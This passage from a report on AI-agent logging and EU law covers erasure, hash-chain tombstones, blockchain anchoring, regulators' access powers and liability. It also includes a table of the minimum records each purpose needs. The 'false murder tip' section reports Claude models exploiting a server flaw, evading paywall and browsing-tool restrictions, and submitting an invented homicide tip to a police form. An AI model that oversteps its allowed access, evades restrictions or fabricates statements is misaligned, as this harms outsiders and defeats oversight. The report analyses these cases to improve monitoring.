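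Deleting an entry also normally breaks a log's hash chain. Sharif's solution is a tombstone, a record that replaces the deleted content and keeps the chain intact. The tombstone must preserve the old entry's hash, which the auditor has to accept but cannot recalculate. An operator could misuse tombstones to remove an embarrassing entry, so an auditor should ask for the erasure request behind each one.

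### Erasure and permanent ledgers

Nobody can delete an individual payment from Ethereum. If a shop refunds a customer there in digital dollars, the customer's Ethereum address and the amount stay public. The address counts as personal data if someone can link it to a person.

In draft guidelines from April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises against storing personal data on a blockchain if doing so conflicts with data protection principles. It says technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the law. It also warns that if the designers provided no way to erase data, compliance might require deleting the whole blockchain. That is hardly possible on a public network, so in practice the advice is to keep personal data off the chain from the start.

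Anchoring can fit this advice because it puts only a hash on the chain. A hash may still reveal a guessable entry, so the harness should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. If a customer asks for erasure, the shop deletes the entry and the random number. Nobody can then connect the hash left on the chain to the customer by guessing. France's privacy regulator similarly wrote in 2018 that destroying the secret elements behind such a hash comes close to erasing the data. The remaining entries can still be verified, but the anchor can no longer prove what the deleted one contained.

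The payment is harder to deal with. The shop can delete its file linking the customer's name to the address, but an exchange where the customer has an account may hold a record of the same link. Paying the refund by card would avoid this.

### Who can demand the records

Under the AI Act, national authorities can require providers of high-risk systems to give them access to the logs. *Article 26* of the Act separately requires deployers to cooperate with these authorities. The EU's AI Office supervises some systems instead, particularly where one company develops both the model and the system that uses it.

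The European Union's *Regulation 2026/1744* (2026) gives the AI Office strong powers over those systems. The Office can start with a simple request, which a company may decline, though any answer it gives must be correct. The Office can also issue a binding decision, enter business premises, copy data and question staff. It can order a company to explain its system and retain the documents and data needed for an assessment. A company that refuses an inspection risks daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

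The AI Office has five years from an infringement to impose a penalty, but a provider may lawfully delete its logs after six months if that period suits the system's purpose. If the office investigates a decision later in the five years, the logs may already be gone, and a retention order cannot recover them.

People outside government have weaker rights. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, must request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must ask the company for them if necessary. The refund customer can use the GDPR to get a copy of their personal data, which would include their messages but not the shop's prompts or the agent's other work. Journalists and researchers have no general right to the logs. METR, for example, got access to Anthropic's transcripts through an agreement with the company.

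The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If someone shows a plausible claim for injury or property damage, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. This gives companies a reason to keep logs for longer than six months, since they may need them to defend themselves. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a customer whose agent had traded badly.

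### The false murder tip

Even if a log is kept and authorities can access it, it might not be read in time. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described several kinds of unwanted action by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form.

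Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. One of the pages was a police department's form for tips about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

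Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the tip to about 11:30 pm on 18 July. The tip entered the police department's records, but the notification email went to spam. Anthropic's test logs also contained it, but Anthropic did not find it until 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The log was good evidence once someone looked at it. It preserved the exact text, and comparing that text with the page shows that the model made up the sighting. The instructions explain part of the failure, because they should have banned forms but didn't. None of these findings required replay. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it had found to be minimal, which seems fair for a tip that no detective followed up, though the spam filter did more than the log to limit that impact.

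The AI Act's reporting rules might not have shortened the delay. A provider generally has to report a serious incident, such as serious damage to property, within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and a death within 10 days. A false tip in the spam folder would probably not count as a serious incident. Even for a worse event, neither deadline would have started until September, because a company does not become aware of an incident through a log nobody has read. Deployers of high-risk systems have to monitor them, but Article 26 does not specify how often anyone must review the logs.

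The six-month minimum could also be too short. Anthropic did not find the January 2026 break-in until August. A company that deleted its logs after exactly six months would have destroyed the transcript by then.

When an agent's actions affect outsiders, reviewing logs promptly is therefore at least as important as keeping them for a long time. With a simple rule that alerted them whenever an agent submitted a form to a government website, staff would probably have caught the false tip the next morning. Anthropic instead switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

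### Matching records to their purpose

None of these laws requires a particular kind of replay, and many purposes don't need replay at all. A company reporting an incident must quickly establish what happened and who was affected, which it can do from a short log. A court deciding who should pay for a loss may need to know whether a planted sentence caused it, which can take hundreds of new runs of the agent. The table lists the minimum that would normally be enough for each purpose.

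| Purpose | Least record | Replay needed |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | The time, the action with its arguments and result, the affected party, and the agent's version. Someone has to review the log promptly. | None |
| Compliance checks | Every field that the rule depends on, including approvals, blocked attempts and a reliable order of events | None for the original run. Playback of the approval decisions can test a changed rule. |
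| Liability | The compliance record, the context at the disputed step, the chain of authorisation, and outside confirmation such as a payment receipt, kept until the time for claims has passed | Playback, to separate a software fault from the model's choice. Resampling, if the parties dispute whether a particular input caused the loss. |
| Independent investigation | The exact context and settings for every step, tool results, sub-agents' logs and any available reasoning text, stored where neither the agent nor its operator can change them | Resampling with edited inputs, which requires access to the same model. Re-execution can also help to check the log if the operator used deterministic software from the start. |
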